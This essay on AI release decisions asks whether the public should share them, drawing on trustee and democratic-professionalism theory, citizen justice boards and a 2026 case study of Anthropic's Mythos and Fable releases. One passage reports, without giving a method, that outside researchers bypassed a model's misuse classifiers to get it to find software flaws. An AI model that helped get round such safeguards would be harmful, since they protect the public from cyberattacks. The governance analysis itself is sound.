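# Public participation in AI developers' release and deployment decisions

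## Release decisions and who makes them today

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about whether, when, to whom and on what terms to make a model available, or whether to withdraw one already released. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make these choices about systems that can write software, do biology research or break into computer networks, so the effects reach many people who never use the systems. Those people and the users together are the affected public, and they currently have almost no part in the decision. Writers on the subject disagree about whether they should have one, and about whether it should go beyond consultation, in which a company asks people for their views but is free to ignore them.

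### What a release decision contains

Whether to release a model at all gets the most attention, but much of the decision is about the terms of release. A developer chooses the release date and the customers, or the rules by which customers qualify. It also decides which requests the model will refuse, how long to keep users' data for monitoring, and what to charge (a high enough price excludes people about as effectively as refusing them access). After launch, it can tighten or loosen any of these terms, or withdraw the model.

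Developers' options range from narrow to wide access. Under internal use, only the company's own staff work with the model. This is deployment, which means putting a model into actual use, but not release. Internal use can already matter to outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company spent several weeks using a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, before it announced the model. A restricted release gives a model only to organisations the developer has selected. General access opens it to anyone who signs up or pays, while the model stays on servers that the developer or its cloud partners run. With open weights, the developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, so anyone can run or alter the model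 on their own machines.

A developer can switch off access to a model that runs on servers it controls, whether the users are its own staff, a few selected firms or the whole world. It cannot recall open weights once people have copied them. Even switching off access does not undo every effect of earlier access. An attacker who used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw, and a rival who trained a competing system on the model's answers, a practice known as distillation, keeps that system. A thief who copied the weights also keeps them, a danger that Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* raised about Mythos Preview in particular. These limits favour widening access in steps, because every step short of open weights leaves the developer some room to stop. They also make outside input most valuable early on, before the irreversible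 step.

OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages in 2019, and much of the public argument about release decisions dates from then. In February it announced the model but held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a much smaller version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full weights in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought the staged release was sensible practice for more dangerous systems. Others complained that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and kept outside researchers from checking its work. Several universities studied the model's risks during the staged release, but OpenAI decided when to release each version.

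### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models in 2026 took in nearly every kind of release decision, short of open weights, in about twelve weeks.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. One example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, and it wanted defenders to find and fix the flaws first. So it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Bloomberg Law's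 *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) confirmed the arrangement the next day. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

Reactions to the restriction were divided. Willison (2026) accepted it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Platformer worried that it centralised power, because a private company under hardly any regulation now had the means to break into much of the world's software. Both views can be right, since a company can make the correct choice about a dangerous model even if it shouldn't be the only one deciding.

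On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also cautioned that general access would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

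One week later, Anthropic launched a public version and said its safeguards were robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly this happened, as the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months earlier. Anthropic published test results to support the change, but it had both set the standard for the safeguards and judged whether they met it.

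In June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two sets of terms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the existing Glasswing partners. Anthropic charged the same for both models, $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output. Its rates for Mythos Preview were two and a half times as high. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days to look for attacks.

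Only some of these terms were technical judgements. Anthropic routed most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. It explained that it had wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. It planned to let a small number of biology researchers apply for a version without that block. Testing can measure how many harmless questions a classifier will catch, but it can't determine whether an earlier launch justifies the loss to the scientists who ask them. A researcher working on a gene therapy, or a patient waiting for one, might have weighed that tradeoff differently.

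On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) report the suspension and its end.

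The US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the directive gave no specifics of the security concern, that the flaws were minor, and that other public models could find them too. The company argued that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts.

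On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised US agencies expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test them before a broad release. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of approved customers in late June after a government request, and that the government's role before a release remained unsettled and ad hoc.

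### Who had a say

Anthropic made all of these decisions except the one that the government forced on it. According to its announcements, it talked to the Glasswing partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and several US government departments. The UK's AI Security Institute and private testing organisations probed Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and selected customers tried the model early. These groups had technical knowledge, important software to protect, money to spend or legal power over the company.

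The announcements don't mention any attempt to consult anyone else. Hospital patients have an interest in whether attackers get a tool like Mythos before their hospital has repaired its systems. Customers of small banks that were not on the partner list have a similar interest, as does almost everyone in a country with no partners. None of them had a way to comment on the date, the list or the safeguards.

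The partners and the administration represented the people affected only to a limited extent. The partners want to protect their own users, so their interests match those users' interests on fixing flaws. The match is much less obvious on who else should receive the model, since some of those others are the partners' competitors. An elected administration can act for the public, but it answers to American voters, and its order affected foreigners, who can't vote. American voters themselves learned of the order only once it was in force.

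### What polls find

American polls from autumn 2026 show broad unease about how AI companies are proceeding, but they show less about what people would prefer instead.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported on a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The survey ran from 24 to 28 September and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the US, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. It also found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. In the same month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

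Those results concern speed and rules, but Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers who should hold authority. Respondents picked the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% of respondents trusted none of the options. Respondents seem to want different experts, ones without a stake in the product. The poll is weak evidence for or against lay participation, because none of the options that Navigator reports is a body of ordinary citizens.

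The most direct support for a public say comes from a poll whose sponsor has a stake in the issue. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that voters in both parties would rather leave the course of AI to the American public than to Silicon Valley billionaires. The pollsters interviewed 1,502 registered voters in September for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry opposed in his failed run for Congress. If the questionnaire offered the choice in similar terms, large majorities are unsurprising, because few people would choose billionaires over the public. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. Bores is campaigning on the subject anyway, and Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, quoted him as saying that even the questions people are asking about AI are "up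 for grabs".

"A say" could mean anything from electing a Congress that writes stricter rules to sitting on a panel that votes on a launch date. None of these findings shows whether people want to help decide whether to release a particular model, or would accept a decision made by a group of their fellow citizens.

### The question of right

A company can defend its control over release decisions on two grounds. It built the model and owns it, and owners ordinarily decide what to sell. It also knows the model better than anyone else, and very few people could have judged in June 2026 whether Fable 5's classifiers would hold.

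Owning a model seems a weak justification for deciding alone whether to release it when a mistake could shut down hospitals that never bought anything from the company. Anthropic's own conduct suggests that it sees the problem, since it has given a separate trust power over who sits on its board and has asked for a law under which governments could stop a release. Expertise is a better justification, but it covers only part of the decision. An engineer can estimate how often a safeguard will fail, but how much risk other people should bear, for whose benefit and how soon, is a different kind of judgement. Companies that survey users about how a model should behave still make that judgement themselves. This leaves open what entitles a company to decide alone and what sharing the decision would involve.

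## The trustee model: experts decide on the public's behalf

Under the trustee model, qualified experts decide for the public and accept a duty to serve it in return. Doctors and lawyers have long defended their authority this way, and a developer that wants to defend deciding alone can use the same argument. The political theorist Albert Dzur calls this model social trustee professionalism. According to the National Civic League's *Professionalism and Democratic Innovation in America*, Dzur's social trustees serve the public through high standards of practice, a concern for some area of social life, and self-regulation. The public has to trust that they are competent and follow their own ethical codes.

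### Where the model comes from

Brint's history of the trustee model, in *Professional Responsibility in an Age of Experts and Large Organizations*, begins with medicine, law and the ministry. These occupations dealt with life, liberty and salvation, so clients needed to trust the person they paid. In the 19th century, large organisations began to employ salaried engineers, accountants, social workers and other experts, and writers such as the English historian R. H. Tawney extended the trustee ideal to them. Tawney wrote that professionals might grow rich, but the purpose of their work was to produce health, safety, knowledge or good law. Brint dates the heyday of this view to 1880–1930.

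The American sociologist Talcott Parsons gave a less flattering account that is more useful here. *The Professions and Social Structure* (1939) traced professional authority to technical competence rather than general wisdom or higher moral character, so that authority ends where the expert's field ends. Parsons also argued that doctors are no more altruistic than business people. In his view, both want achievement and the recognition that comes with it, but their institutions lead them to pursue these in different ways. Society expected doctors to treat patients who might never pay, but let businesses turn away bad credit risks and advertise aggressively. His later encyclopedia entry *Professions* defined a full profession as one with formal training and some way of testing it, skill in applying that training, and institutions that make sure members use their competence responsibly.

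If Parsons was right, what AI researchers' workplaces reward matters more than whether the researchers are good people. If a company promotes people for launching products, even a conscientious researcher there may not resist that pressure for long.

Brint thinks the trustee ideal has mostly faded. He and Charles Levy coded speeches that leaders of ten professional associations gave between 1875 and 1995. Until the Great Depression, the speakers most often appealed to their profession's service to civilisation. By 1970–1995, only about a quarter of the themes were social or cultural, and much of the rest concerned committees and membership. Leaders of the chemists and mechanical engineers had mostly talked about technical achievements all along. Speeches are weak evidence of how people behave at work, but they show what leaders thought worth claiming in public. Brint calls the newer outlook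 "expert professionalism", in which specialists take pride in their skill and use it to advance their employer and themselves. He finds the older ideal surviving in school teaching, public law and parts of general medicine. It is uncommon in work that is mainly quantitative, well paid and done for profit-making corporations, a description that fits AI research closely.

### Trustees, delegates and technocrats

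A trustee may act against what people currently want, but has to act for their benefit and answer to them for the results. Edmund Burke described this role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that their member of parliament owed them his judgement and would betray them if he gave it up to follow their opinion. He was rejecting the role of a delegate, who follows instructions. A trustee also differs from a technocrat, who claims authority from knowledge alone. In a release decision, a trustee could hold back a model that millions of people were impatient to use. A delegate would find out what the public wanted and do it, even if she thought it a mistake, while a technocrat would treat the test results as settling the question.

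A trustee can turn into a technocrat without anyone's intentions changing. Dzur (2008), in *Democratic Professionalism*, describes how Herbert Croly and Walter Lippmann, American writers of the early 20th century, wanted trained specialists to work at some distance from politics and act in the public's best interests, even if the public did not immediately see it. Croly and Lippmann relied on elections to hold these specialists, and the officials who appointed them, responsible for failures. AI companies have no counterpart to those elections, because the public chooses neither their leaders nor the people who appoint those leaders.

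Elections don't fully solve the problem either. Dzur gives the example of professional local government managers, who use their expertise to decide on budgeting, planning and services. Voters can replace the politicians above these managers, but Dzur worries that this style of management can "shrink the space of democratic authority", because residents take no part in the decisions and may not know about them.

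### The argument, tested on a release decision

Set out in full, the trustee argument runs as follows:

1. The decision requires knowledge that few people have.
2. Laypeople cannot check the experts' judgement.
3. The experts have a real commitment to the public's interest.
4. Training, peer discipline and sanctions keep them to it.
5. So the experts may decide for the public.

A release decision requires rare knowledge, as the judgement about Fable 5's classifiers did. But a hospital's IT manager knows better than Anthropic how long the hospital needs to install a software fix, and a biologist knows better how her work suffers when a classifier blocks a harmless question. On Parsons's view of authority, an AI researcher has no special standing on either point. The knowledge is also rare partly because few people have access to the model. Many security specialists outside the company have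 the skill to test a model but no access to it. Amazon's researchers, who had access to Fable 5, got round its safeguards.

Most laypeople can't check a safety evaluation. Eriksen and Andreassen (2025), in *Symposium*, introduce an article by Eva Krick on how people decide whether to trust an expert whose competence and integrity they can't assess directly. They rely on indirect signs, such as the expert's employer, position, certificates and record. These signs don't help much with release decisions. The employer is the company that profits from the release, no certificate exists for the job, and a few years of launches make a short record, especially when each model can do things the last one couldn't. Other experts could check the work, though, so laypeople's inability to do so is at least as good a reason to give the decision to independent specialists as to leave it with the developer.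 The harder it is to check an expert, the more damage a careless or dishonest one can do before anybody notices, so this inability is also a reason to demand strong discipline and can't substitute for it.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, which presumably cost it revenue, is some evidence of the company's commitment. But it is weak evidence of what the company would do if waiting meant losing its position to a rival. Even sincerely committed experts can overlook some people. Brint points out that doctors at first resisted or overlooked the treatment of AIDS because they associated the disease with stigmatised groups, and that activists had to change the agenda. A company could likewise work hard to protect "the public" while thinking mainly of its customers and the countries where it has partners.

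The premise about discipline is the weakest of the four when applied to AI. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, but AI researchers need no licence and no professional body can bar them from the field. *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (Ní Fhaoláin and Hines, 2020) proposed filling this gap with a new regulated profession, the "AI architect". A company would need its architect's certification before it could describe a product as trustworthy, and an architect who broke professional obligations could face disciplinary proceedings or a lawsuit. Employees who object to a product on their own have few options, but an architect would have a solid reason to refuse to certify it because her accreditation would be at stake. However, a company could do without the certificate unless the law or its customers insisted on one.

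Peer discipline has also failed the public in professions that do have it. Daniel Muzio, in the same symposium, cites Enron, Parmalat, the financial crisis and the opioid epidemic as cases where professional gatekeepers failed systematically, and in some scandals lawyers and accountants joined in the wrongdoing. Eriksen and Andreassen conclude that self-regulation has proved insufficient and that outside regulation and sanctions seem necessary. But the public must also trust the outside supervisors, and Shapiro, in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, found that the rules, entry restrictions, policing and insurance-like arrangements that guard against unfaithful trustees also create new opportunities for abuse.

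Even if all four premises held, they would justify letting a profession decide, and a company isn't a profession. A profession spans many employers, decides who may join, and can punish a member whom the employer would rather protect. A doctor who leaves a hospital keeps her licence and her duty. A company chooses its own staff, sets their targets and can dismiss them, and it loses money when a launch is delayed. In *Public Work and Democratic Professionalism*, Levine writes that Dzur's social trustees believe professions deserve their monopolies. An AI company has a monopoly over its model because it built the model, which is a claim of ownership rather than trusteeship.

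Larson (2018), in *Professions Today*, compares how doctors and engineers tried to establish themselves as professions in England and the United States. In the 19th century engineers arguably had the better claim to scientific knowledge, but their dependence on large, powerful employers held them back. Doctors sold their services to individual, unorganised patients. Anyone who hopes AI researchers will discipline their own industry has to explain why they would do better than the engineers did.

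### Who in a company could be the trustee

Expertise and conscience belong to particular people in a company, not to the company itself. The candidates for trustee are the individual researcher, the safety team, the chief executive and the board.

The researcher comes closest to Parsons's expert. She may know better than anyone how a safeguard fails. But Brint notes that professionals generally lack line authority, the power to give orders within an organisation's management. She can object, resign or speak publicly, but the launch may still go ahead. She may also have seen only the part of the evidence she worked on.

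A safety team's job is to look for harm, and it can combine separate pieces of information to find it. Brint argues that large organisations need specialised offices like this because even a heroic individual lacks the time and range of skills to meet every responsibility that society places on a profession. His examples come from universities, which have review boards to protect human research subjects. He observes that such offices represent the university, not the professional body. A safety team likewise works for the company, and unless it has a veto, it can only advise the person who decides how much danger is acceptable.

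The chief executive can stop a launch, but his authority differs in kind from an expert's. Parsons illustrates the difference with a company treasurer, who can sign very large cheques because of his office and needn't be any better at signing than his subordinates. Similarly, a chief executive's power over releases comes from the board that appointed him, even when he is an excellent scientist. Parsons also suggests that executives face so many intangibles that they may always have to "play it by ear". If so, it would be hard to write down standards for release decisions that other executives could enforce.

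Brint places fiduciary responsibilities with governing boards and senior managers, since they provide the budgets and staff. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put another party's interests before one's own. Company directors already have one, but they ordinarily owe it to the company and its shareholders, not to outsiders such as hospital patients in another country. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, is an attempt to make its board consider wider interests. Directors also depend on the staff, and usually on the chief executive, for information about what a model can do.

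The people who know the most have the least power to stop a launch, and nobody in an ordinary company owes the affected public an enforceable duty. A developer could narrow the gap between knowledge and power by letting its safety team block a launch unless the board overruled the team in writing, and by protecting team members from dismissal for using that power. This would make a conscientious internal decision more likely, but it wouldn't give anyone outside the company a way to hold the decision-makers to account.

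### The radical critique

Some critics think the trustee ideal is mistaken even for real professions. Dzur calls this the radical critique and describes its targets as technocrats, disabling experts and task monopolists. The mood behind it was strong by 1967, when the writer Paul Goodman taught a course on professionalism in New York. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he defined professionals as autonomous people who answer to their peers and are bound by a spoken or unspoken oath to benefit their clients and the community. He invited a physician, an engineer, an architect and other friends to speak, and his students dismissed them as "liars", "finks" and "mystifiers".

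Critics say technocrats take political choices away from everyone else by turning them into technical ones. Brint quotes the sociologist Daniel Bell, who in 1973 described a new "intellectual technology" that replaced intuitive judgement with algorithms. A company that announces a safety threshold similarly treats a political choice as a technical one. Any competent tester can establish whether a model blocks 99% of attacks of a certain kind. But choosing 99%, when 95% would allow an earlier launch and 99.9% would block more harmless requests, means deciding how much danger and inconvenience other people should put up with.

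Ivan Illich, a priest turned social critic, made the best-known argument that professions disable the people they serve. He thought that professions had gained the power to tell people what they need, and that people who depend on them lose the ability to manage for themselves. In the essay collection *Disabling Professions*, Illich, Irving Zola and colleagues attacked the power and mystery of medicine, education and law. Zola argued in his essay that medicine was taking over the role of religion and law in controlling behaviour and was becoming "the new repository of truth", with experts who only seemed morally neutral making the final judgements. The worry about dependence applies fairly directly to AI. If developers make every release decision, citizens and officials get no practice in judging one, and developers can later cite that inexperience as a reason to keep them out.

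The case against experts who monopolize a task comes from sociologists such as Eliot Freidson and Magali Sarfatti Larson. In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Larson described professions as projects for turning scarce knowledge into protected market positions, guaranteed by the state. Mainstream doctors competed with homeopaths for patients, and by her account they didn't win by demonstrating that they knew more. An AI developer has even more control over its task than a medical association has over medicine, because it controls who can study the model. Researchers objected to this control in 2019, when they complained that OpenAI was keeping them from checking its claims about GPT-2.

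A defender of the trustee model can answer that skill matters more than the critics allow. Brint imagines one doctor with high ideals who can't diagnose properly, and another who diagnoses superbly and has no aims beyond treating the patient well. He would choose the second, as would most patients. The defender can also ask who gains when experts lose authority. As professional self-regulation weakened, the state and corporations took over much of the control, sometimes to consumers' benefit and often for their own reasons. If a safety team inside an AI company lost authority, managers responsible for revenue would most likely gain it, and the public would be no better off. I find no good answer to this point in the radical critique, and some of the critics have softened their views. Larson now says that she overstated how unified the professions were, and that professionals do care about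 the intrinsic value of their work. She still insists on asking to whom experts are accountable.

In *Professionals vs. Democracy*, Dzur (2003) fully accepts neither position, criticising the trustee tradition for an apolitical view of professions and the professions' critics for a "hyperpolitical" view of expertise. The trustee's reply defeats the idea that society should strip experts of authority, but it would take a further argument to show that experts should keep all of it.

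### Knowing the risks and choosing who bears them

Defenders of the trustee model usually start from the claim that experts know more about the risks of a release, and infer too quickly that experts may choose which risks other people will bear.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's experts put the chance of a serious attack on hospitals at 3% if the company releases a model now, and at 1% if it waits four months while hospitals repair their systems. Waiting would also keep a valuable research tool from scientists during that time. Even if every figure were right and everyone affected believed it, the experts would not have shown whether having the tool earlier is worth two percentage points of extra risk. Two equally good experts could accept all the estimates and favour different launch dates, because the choice also depends on how to weigh today's hospital patients against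 the people whom faster research might help, and on whether it matters that the patients never agreed to the risk and the company profits from it.

A defender of the trustee model might object that facts and values can't be separated so cleanly. Experts make value judgements when they decide which harms to test for, what counts as a serious attack, and when they have enough evidence to stop testing. An outsider who receives only the final percentages is relying on those judgements. The objection is correct, and it means that experts will always have some influence over the decision. It also gives outsiders a reason to be involved before testing finishes, because by then experts have already made some of the important choices.

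Society constantly lets some people impose risks on others, as when airlines fly over houses whose owners never consented. A defender of the trustee model could also cite this as a precedent, but legislatures and regulators set the terms on which airlines fly, and voters can eventually change them. The airlines' engineers greatly influence those terms but don't have the final word on how much danger the people below should accept. The statutory process that Anthropic asked for in June 2026 would be a comparable arrangement for AI. Without such a process, a company that calls itself the public's trustee is self-appointed.

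## Democratic professionalism: experts share the decision

Democratic professionalism is Albert Dzur's alternative to the trustee model, in which experts keep their skills and standards but share some of their tasks and authority with laypeople. Dzur took the idea largely from the philosopher John Dewey, who developed it in the 1920s in response to the journalist Walter Lippmann.

### Lippmann and Dewey

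Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925) that citizens cannot follow most public business, because everyone, including politicians and specialists, is an outsider to nearly everything beyond their own work. He concluded that the public should step in only occasionally, mainly at elections, to support or remove the insiders who run things.

Later writers often read this as a call for rule by experts, but Schudson (2008) argues in *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat* that they misread Lippmann. Lippmann wanted experts to collect facts for officials and stay out of policy, and he thought an expert's influence depended on not caring which decision the officials made. There was also little debate between the two men. Dewey reviewed both of Lippmann's books favourably and then answered them in *The Public and Its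 Problems* (1927), but Lippmann never replied.

If Schudson is right, an AI developer's control over releases is hard to defend even on Lippmann's terms. Lippmann separated the people who establish the facts from the people who decide, and those who decided answered to voters. An AI developer measures how dangerous its own model is, decides whether to release it, and earns money from the release.

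Dewey agreed with Lippmann that the public was too scattered to follow policy in detail, and he left technical investigation to specialists. But he thought that specialists who lose touch with other people stop understanding the problems they are supposed to solve. In his example, a shoemaker may know best how to fix a shoe, but the wearer is the better judge of where it pinches. Laypeople only had to judge what the specialists' findings meant for their common concerns, and Dewey suspected that they seemed bad at this mainly because nobody gave them the facts. As Dzur reads him, he wanted engineers, teachers and reporters to work with the public rather than for it. Dewey placed his hopes in face-to-face local communities, but the people affected by an AI model live all over the world.

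### What the term covers

*Revisiting Informal Justice*, by Olson and Dzur, gives the fullest short account of the idea. Democratic professionals recruit laypeople into work that the profession had reserved for itself, a practice Dzur calls task sharing. Laypeople help make decisions, set the agenda, and set the norms that govern the professionals' conduct. The professionals keep some separate authority because they have training that laypeople lack. Dzur found examples in hospital ethics committees, in newsrooms that involved citizens in their coverage, and in criminal justice.

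Sharing a decision with laypeople can make that decision worse. Olson and Dzur cite Alexis de Tocqueville's example of a judge who knows his own verdict would be more just but defers to the jury because jury service teaches citizens to respect the law. They think professionals accept worse decisions partly out of democratic conviction and partly out of self-interest. Shared work can feel more meaningful, and a profession needs public acceptance to keep its privileges. Surgeons, for example, may cut people open only because of a legal exemption that society could withdraw. Of these motives, the need for public acceptance seems most likely to influence an AI company.

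Consultation doesn't meet the definition, because the experts keep every task. A developer that surveys 10,000 people and then picks a launch date itself has only consulted them. It would be sharing a task if it let them set a condition that the launch had to meet.

Public relations can look like shared decision-making. In *Professionalism, Democracy and Civic Education*, an interview with the civic education scholar Harry Boyte, Dzur (2019) complained of "engagement" exercises that exist to justify what a city already wanted to do. Boyte recalled a 1990s project on underage drinking in which university epidemiologists had already decided what eight communities should do and wanted organisers to get the communities to do it. A good test is whether the sponsor knows the result in advance. Olson and Dzur consider symbolic sharing, where citizens attend but have no real authority, worse than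 no sharing at all.

Democratic professionalism also stops well short of abolishing professions. The Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie argued in 1977 that lawyers had stolen conflicts from the people involved, and he wanted professionals to do little more than answer questions. Olson and Dzur call it naive to expect the community to take criminal justice back without professionals, since they saw little sign that communities were trying to and someone still has to protect defendants' rights.

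### Citizen boards in criminal justice

Restorative justice treats a crime primarily as harm to a victim and a community, and expects the offender to repair that harm. Olson and Dzur observed Passages, a restorative justice programme in Salt Lake City, for sixteen months from September 2000. It took 35 offenders in that time, most of whom had shoplifted or stolen from an employer. Each pleaded guilty, but the court held off entering a judgment. The offender then met regularly with a board of three volunteers, a prosecutor, a public defender and a case manager. The board discussed the harm, assigned classes and other tasks, set restitution and followed the offender's progress for about six months. If the offender completed the programme, the judge dismissed the case.

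The professionals kept a good deal of control. The prosecutor chose which cases to send, and the judge could sentence anyone who failed the programme. Before the volunteers met an offender, the case manager wrote an assessment and recommended sanctions. The public defender once took an offender into the hall to warn her not to discuss new charges in front of the board.

Vermont's reparative boards, which began in 1994, give citizens more power to decide. Five or six volunteers meet the offender and decide on community service, reparations or an apology, and no corrections staff sit with them. Officials recruit and train the volunteers and write the guidelines. Under the law in force since July 2026 (Vermont Legislature, *Community Reparative Boards*), a court decides whether to refer an offender, but the board may decline the case and judges whether the offender has completed the programme.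 When the referral isn't part of probation, the offender returns to court for further sentencing if the board declines the case or finds that the offender hasn't completed the programme. The volunteers therefore have real power, but a court and a state commissioner set its limits.

Neither programme worked quite as its designers hoped. In Salt Lake City, the same three volunteers represented the whole community for all sixteen months, and the two lawyers still dominated discussion somewhat after the public defender suggested taking turns. The case manager turned away a volunteer who had been freed from prison on appeal, because she feared he would be biased against the system. Victims rarely came. In two Vermont counts, they were present at 11% and 18% of the meetings for cases with an identified victim. Some Vermont volunteers began to act like professionals and asked for pay, and officials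 worried about creating "little judges". Nearly a quarter of the Salt Lake City offenders seemed to think the programme excessive for what they had done, which fits an older criticism that informal justice extends the state's control over minor offences.

There is some evidence that boards like these are useful. *Longitudinal Analysis of Reparative Probation and Recidivism* compared offenders on reparative probation with statistically similar offenders on standard probation, and found that the reparative group had a significantly lower risk of reconviction over five years. But meeting volunteers was only one part of the programme, so the result doesn't show that sharing authority caused the lower risk.

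An AI company could easily repeat two of Salt Lake City's mistakes. It could screen out panel members who distrust the company, as the case manager did with the former prisoner, and it could let the panel decide only minor matters. Passages excluded felonies and anyone with a history of violence, which was sensible for a new programme. But a developer that let the public choose a chatbot's tone and kept the launch decision for itself would be sharing very little.

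### Three reasons to let laypeople in

In a 1990 article on environmental risk, Daniel Fiorino gave three arguments for public participation that later writers have used widely. The normative argument is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them. The substantive argument is that they know things experts don't. The instrumental argument is that decisions made with them are better accepted and work better.

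*Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance*, by Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues, argues that the three purposes partly conflict, because each leads to a different choice of participants and a different agenda. But advocates often expect one good process to serve all three, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, linked public deliberation to each of them.

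If people have a right to a say, a developer has to include everyone with a stake, at every stage, and let them raise their own concerns even if they have nothing new to tell the experts. For Mythos Preview, that would have meant including hospital patients and people in countries with no Glasswing partner. But the affected public may number billions, and any panel leaves nearly all of them out. Someone left out could reasonably ask why a few dozen strangers have a better claim to decide for her than her elected government. A defender of panels can answer that no single government represents everyone a global product affects, and that companies, not governments, now make most release decisions. This is a good reason to prefer a panel to a company acting alone, but it doesn't give any particular panel authority over the people outside it.

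On the argument from knowledge, fewer people should take part, chosen for what they have seen, and only where they can add something. A nurse knows what happens on a ward when the computers fail. But a company could interview the nurse and keep all its authority, so this argument may support only good consultation. Its defenders can reply that people who only answer questions can't correct which questions are asked. Wesselink and colleagues note that the substantive rationale itself leaves out the power to frame a problem. Lay knowledge is therefore a better reason to let people help set the agenda than to let them vote on the launch.

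A company that mainly wants acceptance has reason to invite those who could block its plans or whose help it needs, such as regulators and large customers. It can leave out patients, who have no leverage. The company has already fixed the goal, so participants can discuss only the details. This gives it a motive to spend as little as it can on creating the appearance of participation. It may still not avoid controversy, since open deliberation can create disputes as well as settle them.

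In practice, acceptance seems to be the usual motive. Wesselink and colleagues interviewed 43 environmental professionals in eleven European countries and found that instrumental reasons dominated, together with a fourth kind they call legalistic, where officials hold a process only because a rule requires it. They also cite an earlier survey of English highway authorities in which the idea that the public has a right to take part was mostly absent.

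### Dividing up a release decision

The Salt Lake City prosecutor could share decisions about cases because he had authority over them. An AI safety researcher usually has no authority over a launch, so the chief executive or the board would have to share that decision, with researchers supplying and explaining the evidence.

A release decision also has to be broken into parts before anyone can share it. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency distinguished assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. It also discusses an objection from the science-policy scholar Harvey Brooks, who thought technical disputes involved so many value judgements that experts and generalists had to work through them together. The five tasks below roughly follow the agency's distinction, but Brooks's point applies to all of them.

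Laypeople can help experts list possible harms, and they should do so early, since testers are unlikely to measure a harm that nobody has listed. A developer could give nurses, water-plant operators and bank customers a plain description of what a model can do and ask what would go wrong in their lives if someone misused it, or if the company withheld it. To make this more than consultation, the company would have to investigate each harm on the list or publish its reason for not investigating it. Specialists would add the dangers only they can foresee. The participants wouldn't need secret technical details, because a nurse can describe the effects of an outage without knowing how an attacker would cause one.

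Measuring capabilities should stay mostly with experts. Few laypeople can tell whether a test of a model's hacking ability is sound, and a bad measurement would mislead everyone who relied on it. Laypeople can still help decide beforehand what counts as a serious attack, but they need some protection from the experts' framing. The Salt Lake City volunteers received the case manager's recommendation before they met the offender, and a safety report that ends with "ready to launch" could steer a panel in the same way. A panel should see the uncertainties and hear from testers whom the company doesn't pay.

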